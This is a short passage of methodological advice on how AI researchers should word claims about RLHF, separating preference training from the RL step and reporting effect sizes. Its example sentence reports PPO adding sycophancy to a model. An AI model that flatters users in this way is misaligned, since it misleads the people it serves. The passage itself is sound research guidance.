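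Saying a behaviour is "due to RLHF" requires as much evidence as saying it is "caused by RLHF", although it sounds more casual. A writer who means the whole process of collecting preferences and training on them can say "preference training", and keep "the RL step" for comparisons with another method that used the same reward model. A claim about the RL step should also give the size of the effect and the amount of optimisation, as in "PPO added 4 points of sycophancy beyond the distilled model at the same proxy score". Readers can then see that the result might not apply to a longer run or another reward model.
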